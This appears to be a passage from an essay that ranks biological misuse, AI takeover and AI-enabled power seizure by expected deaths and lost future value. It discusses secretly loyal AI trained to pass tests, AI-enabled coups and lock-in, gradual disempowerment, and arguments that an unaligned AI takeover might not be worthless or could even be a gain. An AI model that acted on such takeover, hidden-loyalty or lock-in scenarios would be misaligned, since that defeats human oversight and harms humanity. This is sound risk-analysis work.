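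Discounting matters much more. If each year counts for 3% less than the one before, distant centuries add very little, and the limit falls to about 44%. Under Bostrom's assumptions about death rates, Ana would then need about a 15% chance of 1,400-year lives, instead of 0.35%, to rank takeover first based on longer lives alone.

Others think a person who has lived about 70 years has had a full life and gains little from living longer. Bostrom suspects this idea comes from the illness and loneliness of old age, which better medicine might prevent. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

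You might also not be the same person after several centuries. Gustafsson and Kosonen discuss a view on which future years matter less as memories and other psychological connections fade. If each year preserved 99% of the connection to the year before, even an endless life at today's quality would be worth only 99 years to the person now. That would rule out an astronomical $B$ but still allow a $B$ of 4.7.

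AI rulers might share some of the benefits with survivors. Greenblatt's argument that sparing humanity would take almost none of a powerful AI's resources could also apply to providing medicine, although an AI might want to keep people alive without wanting to improve their lives. At $B = 40$, takeover still ranks above misuse unless survivors receive more than about 79% of the benefits they would otherwise have had.

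Sharing the benefits matters even more for the question of delay. Bostrom suggests that the highest acceptable chance of launching a misaligned superintelligence could plausibly be 100%, because it might not kill everyone. But if it killed half of humanity and the rest lived on as they do now, the average person would have 20 expected years left instead of 40. For the launch to increase life expectancy, the survivors would need to live more than another 80 years on average, so the AI would have to give them a large share of the benefits.

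Finally, Ana might think that missing a benefit is less bad than losing something one already has. A takeover survivor who lives as well as before hasn't obviously suffered the same kind of harm as someone who dies. But Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest that death is bad largely because of the life a person would otherwise have had. If Ana counts the 40 years that a pandemic victim would have lived, she needs a reason to ignore the extra years that takeover survivors would otherwise have had. One possible reason is that people already expect and plan for the first 40 years.

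She could compromise by giving missed benefits a lower weight. At $B = 40$, takeover still ranks first as long as a missed year counts for more than about 12% of an expected one. A lower weight also reduces the calculated harm of delay, since people lose the benefits of AI while they wait. At 12%, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of takeover by about 13%, instead of 39%.

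## Ranking by the chance that humanity never recovers

Ben's ranking depends on whether humanity has a future after each catastrophe. The 80 million survivors of the 99% die-off barely affect Ana's death count, but without them no one would be born afterwards.

### Parfit's three outcomes

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, even though the second war would kill only the remaining 1%. He expected most people to think the opposite.

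His reason is that civilisation is only a few thousand years old, while the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. The survivors of a war that killed 99% of people could continue that history, whereas a war that killed everyone would end it near its beginning.

Parfit thought two different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would object to the lost happiness. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness but cares about science, art and progress towards a just world, and expects the greatest achievements to come in later centuries. Someone can therefore reject the total view, along with its repugnant conclusion, and still accept Parfit's comparison. But the two groups would disagree about survivors who never rebuilt, because a billion years of contented farming villages might contain a great deal of happiness and very little science.

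### What the public thinks

Parfit was right that most people see a greater difference between peace and near-extinction than between near-extinction and extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of his comparison to 1,251 people in Britain. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", left out the cause of the deaths, and lowered the death toll for near-extinction from 99% to 80% to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and those who gave the expected order were then asked which difference was greater. With this plain wording, only 23% of them chose the difference between near-extinction and extinction.

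Other participants saw different wordings. One group read about zebras instead of people, and another read about a catastrophe that sterilised people instead of killing them. A third group was asked to remember the long-term consequences and told that humanity could recover unless everyone died. The last group was told that humanity, if it survived, would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table gives the percentage who thought the step from near-extinction to extinction was the greater one.

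| Wording | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | Not tested |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not tested |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate victims and neglect what would come later. The zebra and sterilisation results support the claim about immediate victims, although the sterilisation effect was not statistically significant in the United States. Among people who already worked on or cared most about existential risk, 86% agreed with Parfit on the plain wording, without a reminder of what would come later.

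The 23% probably understates how many people share Parfit's ethics. The plain wording doesn't specify whether the survivors recover, so a participant who expected them to die out or live in misery could fully agree with Parfit about value and still think the first difference was greater. But a reminder to consider the long term signals to participants which answer the researchers find interesting, so the 50% may be too high.

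*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) repeated a simpler question from the 2019 research, whether extinction would be bad at all, but not the three-outcome comparison. Between 66% and 70% of participants in three American and Chinese samples said it would be bad, compared with 78% of American participants in 2019.

It did show that most people's priorities are far from Ben's. Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to reach 30% before prevention should be society's top priority. In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked some participants about a risk to a city of a million people, to make the scale of extinction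 more obvious. This lowered the median threshold from 20% to 9.5%, but didn't change how people wanted to divide resources between extinction and other problems.

### How much future there is to lose

Bostrom counts a catastrophe short of extinction as existential only if the loss is permanent, so the death of 99% of people would qualify only if the survivors never recovered. Toby Ord is concerned with the same kind of permanence in *The Precipice* (2020), which warns that humanity lacks the maturity, coordination and foresight to avoid mistakes from which it could never recover.

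Estimates of what humanity would lose are enormous and vary widely. In a 2013 paper that Schubert and colleagues quote, Bostrom gave at least $10^{16}$ lives of normal length as a conservative figure. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, also make a cautious estimate that leaves out space settlement and digital minds. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper explains the calculation. Suppose there is only a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with 10 billion lives in each century. The expected number of future lives is

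$$0.001 \times 10^{7} \times 10^{10} = 10^{14},$$

or 100 trillion. Any real chance of settling space or creating digital minds makes the number much larger, and Greaves and MacAskill think a reasonable estimate is at least $10^{24}$.

They use these numbers to defend strong longtermism, the claim that effects on the far future matter most in the decisions we face today, even if the "far future" starts a hundred years from now. A large future isn't enough to establish this, because most of what we do may have no lasting effect. So they look for *persistent states*, conditions that tend to last a very long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example. A world with 80 million survivors is a persistent state only if the survivors fail to recover for a very long time.

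To rank misuse against takeover, Ben needs to know what share of the future each can be expected to destroy. He doesn't have to choose between $10^{14}$ and $10^{24}$ for the size of that future, because both risks threaten the same future and its size multiplies both scores equally. Whether he should give such numbers their full weight is a separate problem.

### The recovery calculation

Let $r$ be the probability that the survivors of a 99% die-off never recover. If a failed recovery loses as much of the future as extinction does, the expected long-term loss from the die-off is $r$ times the loss from extinction. The worked example gives the die-off a 0.5% probability and extinction from misuse a 0.01% probability, so the expected losses are

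$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Misuse: } & 0.5\% \times r + 0.01\%\\
\text{Takeover that kills everyone: } & 0.5\%.
\end{aligned}$$

At $r = 5\%$, misuse reduces the future's expected value by 0.035%, and the lethal takeover reduces it about 14 times as much. With $10^{14}$ future lives at stake, that is 35 billion expected lives lost to misuse and 500 billion to takeover. Ana ranks misuse first because of its 48.4 million expected deaths, but those deaths add only about 0.1% to Ben's total for misuse.

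| Chance that survivors never recover ($r$) | Loss from misuse | Loss from lethal takeover | Takeover loss as a multiple of misuse loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 50 |
| 5% | 0.035% | 0.5% | 14 |
| 20% | 0.11% | 0.5% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 0.26% | 0.5% | 1.9 |
| 98% | 0.50% | 0.5% | 1 |
| 100% | 0.51% | 0.5% | 0.98 |

Misuse ranks above takeover only if $r$ is above 98%, so Ben can be very unsure whether the survivors would recover and still be confident that takeover ranks higher. The value of $r$ does affect the size of the gap, and so how much cheaper work on misuse would have to be before he preferred it.

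Two other numbers can reverse the order more easily. One is the chance that misuse causes extinction directly, which the example sets at 0.01%. At $r = 5\%$, misuse ranks first if that chance is above 0.475%. In the tournament, biorisk experts' forecasts for engineered pathogens were above that threshold and superforecasters' were far below it, so Ben's ranking could depend on which group he trusts.

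The other is the chance that the severe pandemic, which kills 80 million people, causes permanent ruin. The calculation sets this chance at zero. The pandemic has a 10% probability, so misuse would rank first if there were a 4.65% chance of permanent ruin once the pandemic happened. A chance that high is hard to believe given the history of the Black Death. The pandemic in the example kills 1% of the world's people, while the Black Death killed about a tenth, including between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, and Europe's population still recovered in about two centuries.

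The calculation counts only death and failed recovery. It gives no weight to a takeover with survivors or to a lasting regime, either of which could ruin the future while leaving people alive. It also assumes that AI systems that had replaced humanity would create nothing of value.

### Would the survivors die out?

Luisa Rodriguez (2020) did the most detailed work on the first stage of recovery, examining whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction within about a generation. She thought extinction exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity died and buildings, roads and power lines survived. She thought it very unlikely if a war or asteroid killed 90% of people, wrecked infrastructure and cooled the climate, and fairly unlikely even if 99.99% died, leaving 800,000. Her best guess was that extinction becomes more likely than survival somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.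 The die-off in the worked example leaves at least a thousand times that many.

Rodriguez is optimistic partly because very few people are needed to repopulate the world. She puts the minimum viable population, the smallest group with enough genetic diversity, at 100 to 1,000 people. A smaller group would have a higher risk of inherited disease but would not necessarily die out. She gives the example of today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews, who descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

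Another reason is that survivors would be scattered. Suppose 8 million people live in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them do is

$$0.99^{800} \approx 0.0003,$$

or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it rises to 45%, but Rodriguez doubts that groups so large would each have a 99% chance of disappearing.

This calculation treats the groups' fates as independent, which is hardest to justify for a pandemic. A drought in one region may not affect another, but a pathogen that had killed 99% of humanity might still be circulating. If there was a 2% chance that it eventually reached and killed everyone, extinction would be at least 2% likely, however well each group coped with hunger and cold. Rodriguez also worries that groups might avoid each other for fear of infection and become too small to last. However, many survivors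 of a pandemic would be immune, and they would have intact buildings and a normal climate, unlike the survivors of a nuclear war.

Survivors would also have to feed themselves. Rodriguez describes the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 well-equipped people died in the Arctic because they didn't know how to hunt as the local Inuit did. But between 1 and 2 billion people today are subsistence farmers. If the pandemic killed people evenly, 10 to 20 million of them would survive, and leftover food would give other survivors time to learn from them.

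All of this is informed guesswork. Rodriguez calls her analysis a first step, and parts of it rest on a few hours of reading and interviews. Yet she may have spent more time on the question than anyone else, according to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*.

### Would they rebuild?

Humanity could avoid extinction and still never return to an industrial society. Jehn (2024) estimates that the return would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500, if people had to start again as hunter-gatherers. Reaching early farming would take about 2,000 years, an estimate based partly on how long agriculture took to become established in the Near East. Going from simple to complex societies would take about 2,500 more, the typical time across 23 historical regions. Industrialisation would take another 500.

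These times assume that recovery succeeds. Jehn thinks the middle step is likely, because societies in China, Europe and the Americas took it independently. The last step, industrialisation, is much less certain because it arguably began only once, in Britain, and spread from there. Historians still disagree about why. If it needed a rare combination of conditions, survivors might wait a very long time for another one. But industrialisation spread from Britain so quickly that no other country had much chance to develop it independently, so the single case is weak evidence of how rare those conditions are.

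The survivors of a pandemic would start with far more than hunter-gatherers had. They could melt down scrap metal, take engines apart, and read about germs and crop rotation in the world's roughly 2.6 million libraries, which a pandemic wouldn't destroy. In Jehn's account, China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in only 50 years by using technology from countries that had already industrialised. He doubts that a society recovering from collapse would have this advantage. That seems too pessimistic for the die-off in the example, because the survivors could learn from the machines and manuals left behind even if no industrialised society remained.

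People may be unable to reproduce an object even when they have one to copy. Europeans largely lost the Roman method of making concrete and didn't recover it until the nineteenth century, although the Pantheon stood in Rome the whole time. Books preserve some knowledge that a ruin can't, but surgeons and toolmakers also rely on skills they learn by working with other people. Small communities lose such skills easily, because few learners ever become as good as their teachers.

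Fuel may be the greatest obstacle to recovery. Earlier generations have already mined much of the most accessible coal. Survivors could use charcoal instead of coal to make steel, but that takes a lot of forest. They could generate electricity from water and wind, but would need industry to build turbines in large numbers. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), expects a world with 80 million survivors to industrialise again, but worries that it would struggle if we used up the accessible coal first. Jehn, who is less hopeful, expects survivors to return to a pre-industrial level within a few thousand years and considers anything beyond that quite uncertain.

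The longer recovery takes, the more time there is for a natural disaster to end it. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If its chance of extinction from natural causes had been 1 in 87,000 each year, it would have had only a 10% chance of lasting that long, so the true rate is probably lower. At the 1-in-87,000 rate, a 5,000-year recovery would carry about a 6% risk of extinction. The 2-million-year record of the genus *Homo* suggests a risk ten times smaller. Both figures may be too low because nobody would be here to study the record if our ancestors had died out.

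Ord's estimates similarly imply that about one full-scale nuclear war in 50 would permanently ruin the future. A war would probably leave far more survivors than the die-off, so Ben should use more than 2% for $r$. His 5% is reasonable if he trusts MacAskill's optimism about industry. If he shares Jehn's doubts, something like 30% or 50% would be easier to defend.

But a failure to industrialise wouldn't necessarily destroy all the value of the future. Around 1800, before industry spread, the world had about a billion people. On the total view, a billion people living worthwhile lives in every generation would preserve part of the value of a future on Earth, but none of the value that depends on reaching space. People in Parfit's second group, who care most about science and art, would count more of the future's value as lost.

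The delay itself matters little if the future is long, because 5,000 years is only 0.0005% of a billion. But if humanity would otherwise last only 100,000 years, spending 5,000 of them rebuilding could take away up to 5% of the future, about as much as the risk of never recovering.

Ben also has a reason to fund work on recovery, such as seed stores, printed manuals or keeping some accessible coal in the ground. If that work lowered $r$ from 5% to 4%, it would protect 0.005% of the future, as much as lowering the chance of a lethal takeover from 0.5% to 0.495%. Ana would see very little value in the recovery work, because it prevents at most 4,000 expected deaths among people now alive, compared with 400,000 for the takeover programme.

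### What kind of society would return

Haydn Belfield, in a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), considers it possible but unlikely that a collapse would lead to extinction or a permanent failure to recover. He thinks it's more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world. Slavery and hereditary rule were common in agricultural societies for thousands of years, and a second industrial society might not abandon them. If such a society built advanced AI, it might make its values permanent.

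A recovered society would also have to get through some dangers a second time. Humanity has survived eight decades with nuclear weapons, but survivors who rebuilt from a pre-industrial level would face that risk again, perhaps with different governments and worse luck.

Ben can include these possibilities by letting $q$ be the share of the future's value that is lost even when recovery succeeds. The expected long-term loss from the die-off, as a share of the loss from extinction, is then

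$$r + (1-r)q.$$

With $r = 5\%$ and $q = 10\%$, this comes to 14.5%, almost three times the loss from failed recovery alone. The total for misuse rises from 0.035% to about 0.08%, but the loss from lethal takeover is still six times as large. Recovered societies would have to lose about 98% of the future's value on average for misuse to rank first.

The survivors might instead build better societies, since seeing what dangerous technology did could make them more careful with it. If recovered societies were on average about 5% better than ours would have been, $q$ would be negative and the long-term loss from the die-off would disappear. Ben would still count the 7.92 billion deaths, but they equal only 0.008% of $10^{14}$ future lives. Many people would take that as an argument against his way of counting.

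$q$ could also be close to 100% in some cases. If one group took power during the rebuilding and its successors never lost it, humanity could regain its full population and industry but not most of what made recovery worth hoping for.

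## Weighing lasting bad rule by humans or by AI

So far, Ben's score counts a catastrophe only if humanity dies out or never rebuilds. But a civilisation can survive and still lose most of its value through *lock-in*, in which bad rulers or bad values become fixed in place. If a dictator conquered the world and AI systems enforced the same rules for the next billion years, there might be as many future people as Ben hoped for, but they would live only as the dictator allowed.

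Preventing extinction can make the future worse. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a hypothetical world in which small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the chance of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, which would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted.

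Let $P$ be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and $K$ the value of the future if we avoid it. Compared with a baseline $b$, a policy $x$ changes the expected value of the future by

$$(P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b).$$

If the future without a world government is worth 1, the government adds 0.01 by lowering extinction risk and subtracts 0.05 through worse rule, so it does more harm than good. It would still be the right choice under Bostrom's rule of thumb, "Maxipok", by which people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Maxipok leaves out the second half of the formula, the loss from worse rule.

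### How a small group could take power

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. A general planning a coup needs soldiers who will follow orders and officials who will keep the country running, and any of them might refuse. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove the need for this cooperation.

In the simplest case, open loyalty, a head of state replaces soldiers and officials with obedient AI systems. Each replacement might look like an ordinary efficiency measure until nobody was left who could refuse an order.

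A loyalty could also be secret. Someone at an AI company might train a system to behave normally in tests but serve that person when an opportunity came. If armies and ministries then adopted the system, they would themselves be installing agents loyal to that person. The loyalty could spread further if the company used the system to build later ones.

A small group might also have much better AI than everyone else. The leaders of a company or a government project could keep their strongest systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, develop weapons and break into other countries' computers. A million copies of a capable system could do work that once needed a large organisation, and far fewer people would be able to expose a plot.

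A coup of this kind could fail by handing power to the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and couldn't easily use humans to control those systems. Seizure of power by humans is therefore linked to AI takeover, and a human regime can last only if its AI systems do what the rulers want.

### What could make a regime permanent

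Every dictatorship in history either has ended or is still young compared with the timescales Ben cares about. Dictators die, their successors want different things, rivals invade, subjects revolt, and institutions drift from their founders' aims. A regime could ruin the long-term future only if AI removed nearly all of these causes of change.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain how AGI might make a regime last. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. In William MacAskill's summary of their argument, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AGI to understand it, with the goal of enforcing it. The power gives that AGI control of the army and police, or builds military and police AIs that obey it. It stores copies of the AGI in many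 places so no single attack or accident can destroy them all. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to bringing back the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

AI systems trained to closely imitate a ruler would largely solve the problem of succession. Stalin's death in 1953 changed the Soviet Union, but if he had been able to train close imitations of his personality, copies could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. Medicine that stopped ageing might have a similar effect by keeping the same ruler in office.

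Revolt would also become harder. AI police wouldn't sympathise with protesters, and future rulers might be able to choose the preferences of the people and AI systems they create. MacAskill expects most subjects of such a regime would support it because someone had designed them to. The regime could then last without much surveillance or violence.

Rivals are harder to rule out. One country might gain such a lead in AI that no other could challenge it. Otherwise a regime would last only if territory were much easier to defend than to conquer. MacAskill thinks this could be true of star systems because they are so far apart. But easy defence would protect free societies too, so a dictator who controlled a tenth of the settled stars might ruin only about a tenth of the future.

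Drift may be the most serious objection. Checks against the original AGI reduce drift, but rules written this century would eventually have to cover situations nobody had imagined. A system might govern badly enough to fail if it never reinterpreted those rules, but reinterpreting them could lead it to enforce something its founders would not recognise.

Long timescales strengthen the objection. A regime with a one-in-a-million chance of collapse each year would last a million years on average, which is only a thousandth of a billion-year future. It would need to be far more secure than that to do the damage Ben fears.

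MacAskill replies that a regime can become more secure over time. A regime that is safe for ten years can use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, until it reaches what he calls lock-in escape velocity. Starting from ten years, it would need 27 such stages to last a billion years. The chance of completing them all would be only about 6% if each stage had a 90% chance of success, and 76% if each had a 99% chance. The argument therefore works only if the regime soon becomes very secure.

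A regime's influence can also outlast the regime. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a feature of the future locked in once an event has greatly narrowed its possible long-run outcomes, even if the world keeps changing. The first country to dominate the world with AI might later change its government many times, but its early choices could still determine who gets to settle space.

None of this has happened, so the evidence that bad rule could become permanent is an argument about future technology. Holden Karnofsky argues that this could be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he chose lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill, who is more confident, thinks events this century will remove about a third of the variation in how valuable the future could be, mostly through causes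 other than extinction or AI takeover.

### Losing control without a takeover

Humanity might lose control even if nobody tried to seize it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even brutal regimes have eventually collapsed when they failed to meet basic human needs. If AI systems did all this work better and more cheaply, that dependence would disappear.

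In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Suppose a company gains an advantage by replacing its staff with AI. Its competitors then have to do the same or lose business. Young people see fewer jobs ahead and spend less on training, which makes the next replacement easier. As wages shrink, the government depends more on taxes from AI companies and less on its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and changing public opinion, which makes the process harder to stop.

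Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this could end. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich by today's standards but control a shrinking share of the economy. Eventually almost all activity might go into building computers and running calculations that benefit no one. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. Ana would worry much more about the second, but Ben might see both as existential catastrophes, because humanity loses control of its future in either case.

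Well-aligned AI systems might not prevent this, even if they warned their owners. David Duvenaud, who worked on the paper, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that civilisation could head towards outcomes nobody wants, such as growth for growth's sake, even if each system served a particular person or group. An owner who heeded a warning and kept human staff might lose business to a competitor who didn't. Citizens could vote for rules that applied to every company, but that gets harder as their influence declines, and countries that adopted such rules might fall behind countries that didn't.

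*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios in which people gradually lose influence assume uninterrupted AI progress. Mass unemployment might lead to strikes, unrest or a change of government while people still had enough power to halt the process. Kulveit and colleagues admit that they have no concrete plan for stopping it, but that is a separate question from how likely it is.

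### Completing the calculation

The worked example leaves out structural change but includes two outcomes in which most people survive under bad or indifferent rule. Suppose that a takeover with survivors loses 90% of the future's value and a seized regime loses 30%. These invented figures are averages that allow for the chance that control eventually changes hands. The expected long-term losses are

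$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Takeover: } & 0.5\% \times 100\% + 1\% \times 90\% = 1.4\%\\
\text{Power seizure: } & 2\% \times 30\% = 0.6\%.
\end{aligned}$$

Misuse stays at 0.035%, assuming a 5% chance that survivors of the 99% die-off never recover.

| Source | Expected deaths | Rank by deaths | Expected loss of future value | Rank by loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 48.4 million | 1 | 0.035% | 3 |
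| AI takeover | 40 million | 2 | 1.4% | 1 |
| Power seizure | 0.2 million | 3 | 0.6% | 2 |

Power seizure moves from last to second, with about 17 times the long-term loss from misuse. Its loss is also slightly larger than the loss from takeovers that kill everyone, which account for 0.5 points of takeover's 1.4%. The 30% is an average across regimes, some of which would be existential catastrophes. *Beyond Existential Risk* counts a stable global totalitarian regime as an existential catastrophe if the world never escapes it. Someone who ranked only existential risks would include such regimes but ignore those that did less drastic lasting damage.

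Power seizure ranks second as long as the loss under a regime is between 1.75% and 70%, so Ben doesn't need a precise estimate to get this order.

If Ben added gradual disempowerment and thought it also lost 90% of the future's value, it would need a probability of about 0.67% to match power seizure and about 1.6% to match takeover. He would have to include only cases in which nobody was directing events, since the others already count as takeover or power seizure.

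The link between coups and takeovers could also change the scores. If a tenth of the seizures turned into takeovers with survivors because the plotters lost control of their AI systems, power seizure would fall to 0.54% and takeover would rise to 1.58%. Preventing coups would then reduce both risks.

### Arguing about the 30%

The 30% is the chance that a regime becomes permanent multiplied by how much would be lost if it did. A 40% chance of permanence and a 75% loss give 30%. Someone convinced by the argument from drift might lower the chance of permanence to 10%, which would reduce the loss from power seizure to 0.15%, still more than four times the loss from misuse. If they lowered the chance to 2%, the loss from power seizure would be 0.03%, just below the loss from misuse.

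The loss under a permanent regime depends on the ruler. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that a dictator's values could lead anywhere from the best possible future to the worst. MacAskill expects dictators to be worse than average, because people who seek that much power are more likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. A dictator also doesn't have to listen to opposing arguments, which have often driven moral progress.

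There is also a case for optimism, because a ruler with the resources of a galaxy would soon have every luxury they wanted. Even a weak wish to do good might then determine how they used almost everything else. Forethought replies that some selfish desires never run out, such as a wish to own as many stars as possible, and that a moral desire can be mistaken, as it might be if a devout ruler filled the galaxy with temples.

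Small faults could together cause a large loss. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest treating the value of the future as a product of several factors, which might include how happy people are, how free they are and how society treats digital minds. If a regime did 7% worse than a free society on each of five factors, it would lose about 30% of the value. If it did 20% worse on each, it would lose about 67%. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model only allows factors between zero and one, so it can't represent futures that are worse than nothing. It also notes that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have almost none of the value of a near-best one.

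A free society could also fall far short of the best future. In the essay series *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill gives humanity a more than 80% chance of surviving this century, but expects that if it does, the future will be less than 10% as good as the best we could feasibly achieve. If those figures were exactly 80% and 10%, removing every threat to survival would gain 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 80% of 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising the quality of surviving futures from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing every threat to survival.

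These numbers measure the possible gain without accounting for how much of it anyone can achieve. MacAskill thinks improving the quality of the future is probably harder than preventing a catastrophe, and calls this the strongest argument against his view. He therefore gives the two kinds of work similar priority.

Ben measures the 30% loss from a regime that seizes power against what would otherwise happen, so the regime would reduce the future's value from 10% of the best possible to 7%. If free societies would waste most of their opportunities anyway, a dictator may not do much worse, and an unusually thoughtful one might do better.

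How much worse depends largely on whether a free society could reach a very good future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because people design them. In the same way, people who care about doing good might aim for a near-best future and reach it, or bargain with others for enough resources to create part of one. Under a dictatorship, whether this happened would depend on one person or a small group.

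Suppose a free society had a 20% chance of reaching the best future, and otherwise reached a future 5% as good. Its expected value would be 24% of the best. If a seized regime halved the chance of success to 10%, the expected value would fall to 14.5%, a loss of about 40%. If the regime also had a 5% chance of creating a future as bad as the best one is good, the loss would rise to about 61%. The possibility of a cruel ruler could therefore matter more than the competence of the average ruler.

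The 30% figure would be too high if value had a fairly low ceiling. Forethought describes a society of 100 billion happy, free people and says that, by common sense, this society seems to have at least a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future. If the ceiling is close to that level, a dictator who wanted everyone to be happy could run a society worth nearly as much as the best one, although its people would lack the freedom that helped make Forethought's example attractive. A cruel dictator's regime could still be terrible, since a ceiling on value doesn't limit how bad things can get.

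### Would a future run by AI be worthless?

Takeover ranks first because Ben assumes that a world run by AI would be worth almost nothing. That isn't obvious, even if the AI killed everyone. An AI that took over would probably build its own civilisation, so we need to ask how valuable that civilisation would be.

MacAskill also doubts that extinction by other causes would leave our part of the universe empty. If humans died out and most other mammals didn't, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our region at about 50%. If those civilisations would be as good as ours on average, preventing extinction might be worth 75% less than it seems. This would reduce the loss from a pathogen that killed everyone but not the loss from an AI that occupied the same space, so an expanding AI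 civilisation with no value could be worse than the pathogen.

The usual argument that AI rule would be worthless is that human values are fragile. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* explains this argument before disputing parts of the broader case for AI x-risk. An AI with goals slightly different from ours would create the future that best met its goals, and that future might lack something essential. For example, if the AI cared about every human value except consciousness, it might fill the galaxy with sophisticated machines that felt nothing.

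*Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* analyses a 2018 post in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked when we should be glad for an unaligned AI to take our place. He rejected the idea that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they do, arguing that it treats AI systems like children when they may be just as much like corporations. But he thought some unaligned systems could be good successors. As a deliberately implausible example, he imagined simulating the Earth until evolution produced another civilisation, then giving that civilisation control of the real world. Its members wouldn't share all our values, but they might have friendships, art and morality.

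Matthew Barnett goes further in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, arguing that unaligned AI systems could plausibly do more than humans to create what is valuable on the total view. Most people aren't utilitarians, so a future under human control might not contain as much happiness as possible. Consciousness doesn't seem to be rare, so AI systems might be conscious and care about consciousness. They also learn from human writing, so they would probably share our broad moral concepts. In the discussion of the post, Barnett added that well-aligned AI might make a small human population very rich, while unaligned AI could support a much larger population of AI systems, each with less wealth.

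The main reply in that discussion was that most of the value in the future will come from beings who try to create it. Someone who designs the happiest possible lives could produce far more happiness than an economy that uses the same computers and creates happiness only as a by-product. Even two designers who wanted good experiences might disagree about which ones are best, and one might consider the other's worth 100 times less than their own. The commenter expected thoughtful humans to converge on views like his after long reflection, and expected less agreement from AI systems whose training had given them odd and specific goals. Barnett answered that happiness counts just as much if a selfish being creates it for itself, and asked why humans should be more likely than AI systems to aim for good lives.

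Another commenter used a simple model to show how much shared values could matter. It assumes a million possible sets of values that use human moral concepts. Humans hold the commenter's set and 999 others chosen at random, while the AI holds 1,000 chosen at random, which may not include the commenter's. If every set held gets equal resources, the commenter's values get a thousandth of the future under humans and an expected millionth under AI. The result depends on treating every other set of values as worthless. If most of them overlap substantially with the commenter's, as Barnett would expect, the gap could be small.

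An AI that takes over won't be a typical one, since a takeover would be evidence that its training had gone badly wrong, as Tom Davidson points out in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. But training that fails to make an AI accept human control might still give it fairly good values. A human who took over the world would also be unusual, and Davidson thinks humans are more likely than AI systems to be cruel out of sadism or revenge. He leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

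Davidson's optimism depends partly on the kindness of AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest. He worries that future systems will learn mainly from automated tasks that reward them for getting work done, which could give them goals of little value to humans. Good behaviour is also weaker evidence about an AI's values when the AI has no power. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had already considered the question and concluded that human rule would probably be better in expectation.

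Ben can put this disagreement into his calculation. Let $v$ be the value of an AI-run future as a share of the value of the future we would otherwise have. If the AI's civilisation is much larger than any surviving human population, $v$ is about the same whether or not people survive, and takeover loses

$$1.5\% \times (1-v).$$

If $v$ is above 0.6, this is less than the 0.6% from power seizure. If $v$ is above about 0.98, takeover also ranks below misuse. If Barnett is right that AI systems might do more good than humans, $v$ could be greater than 1, and takeover would then be a gain for the long-term future on the total view.

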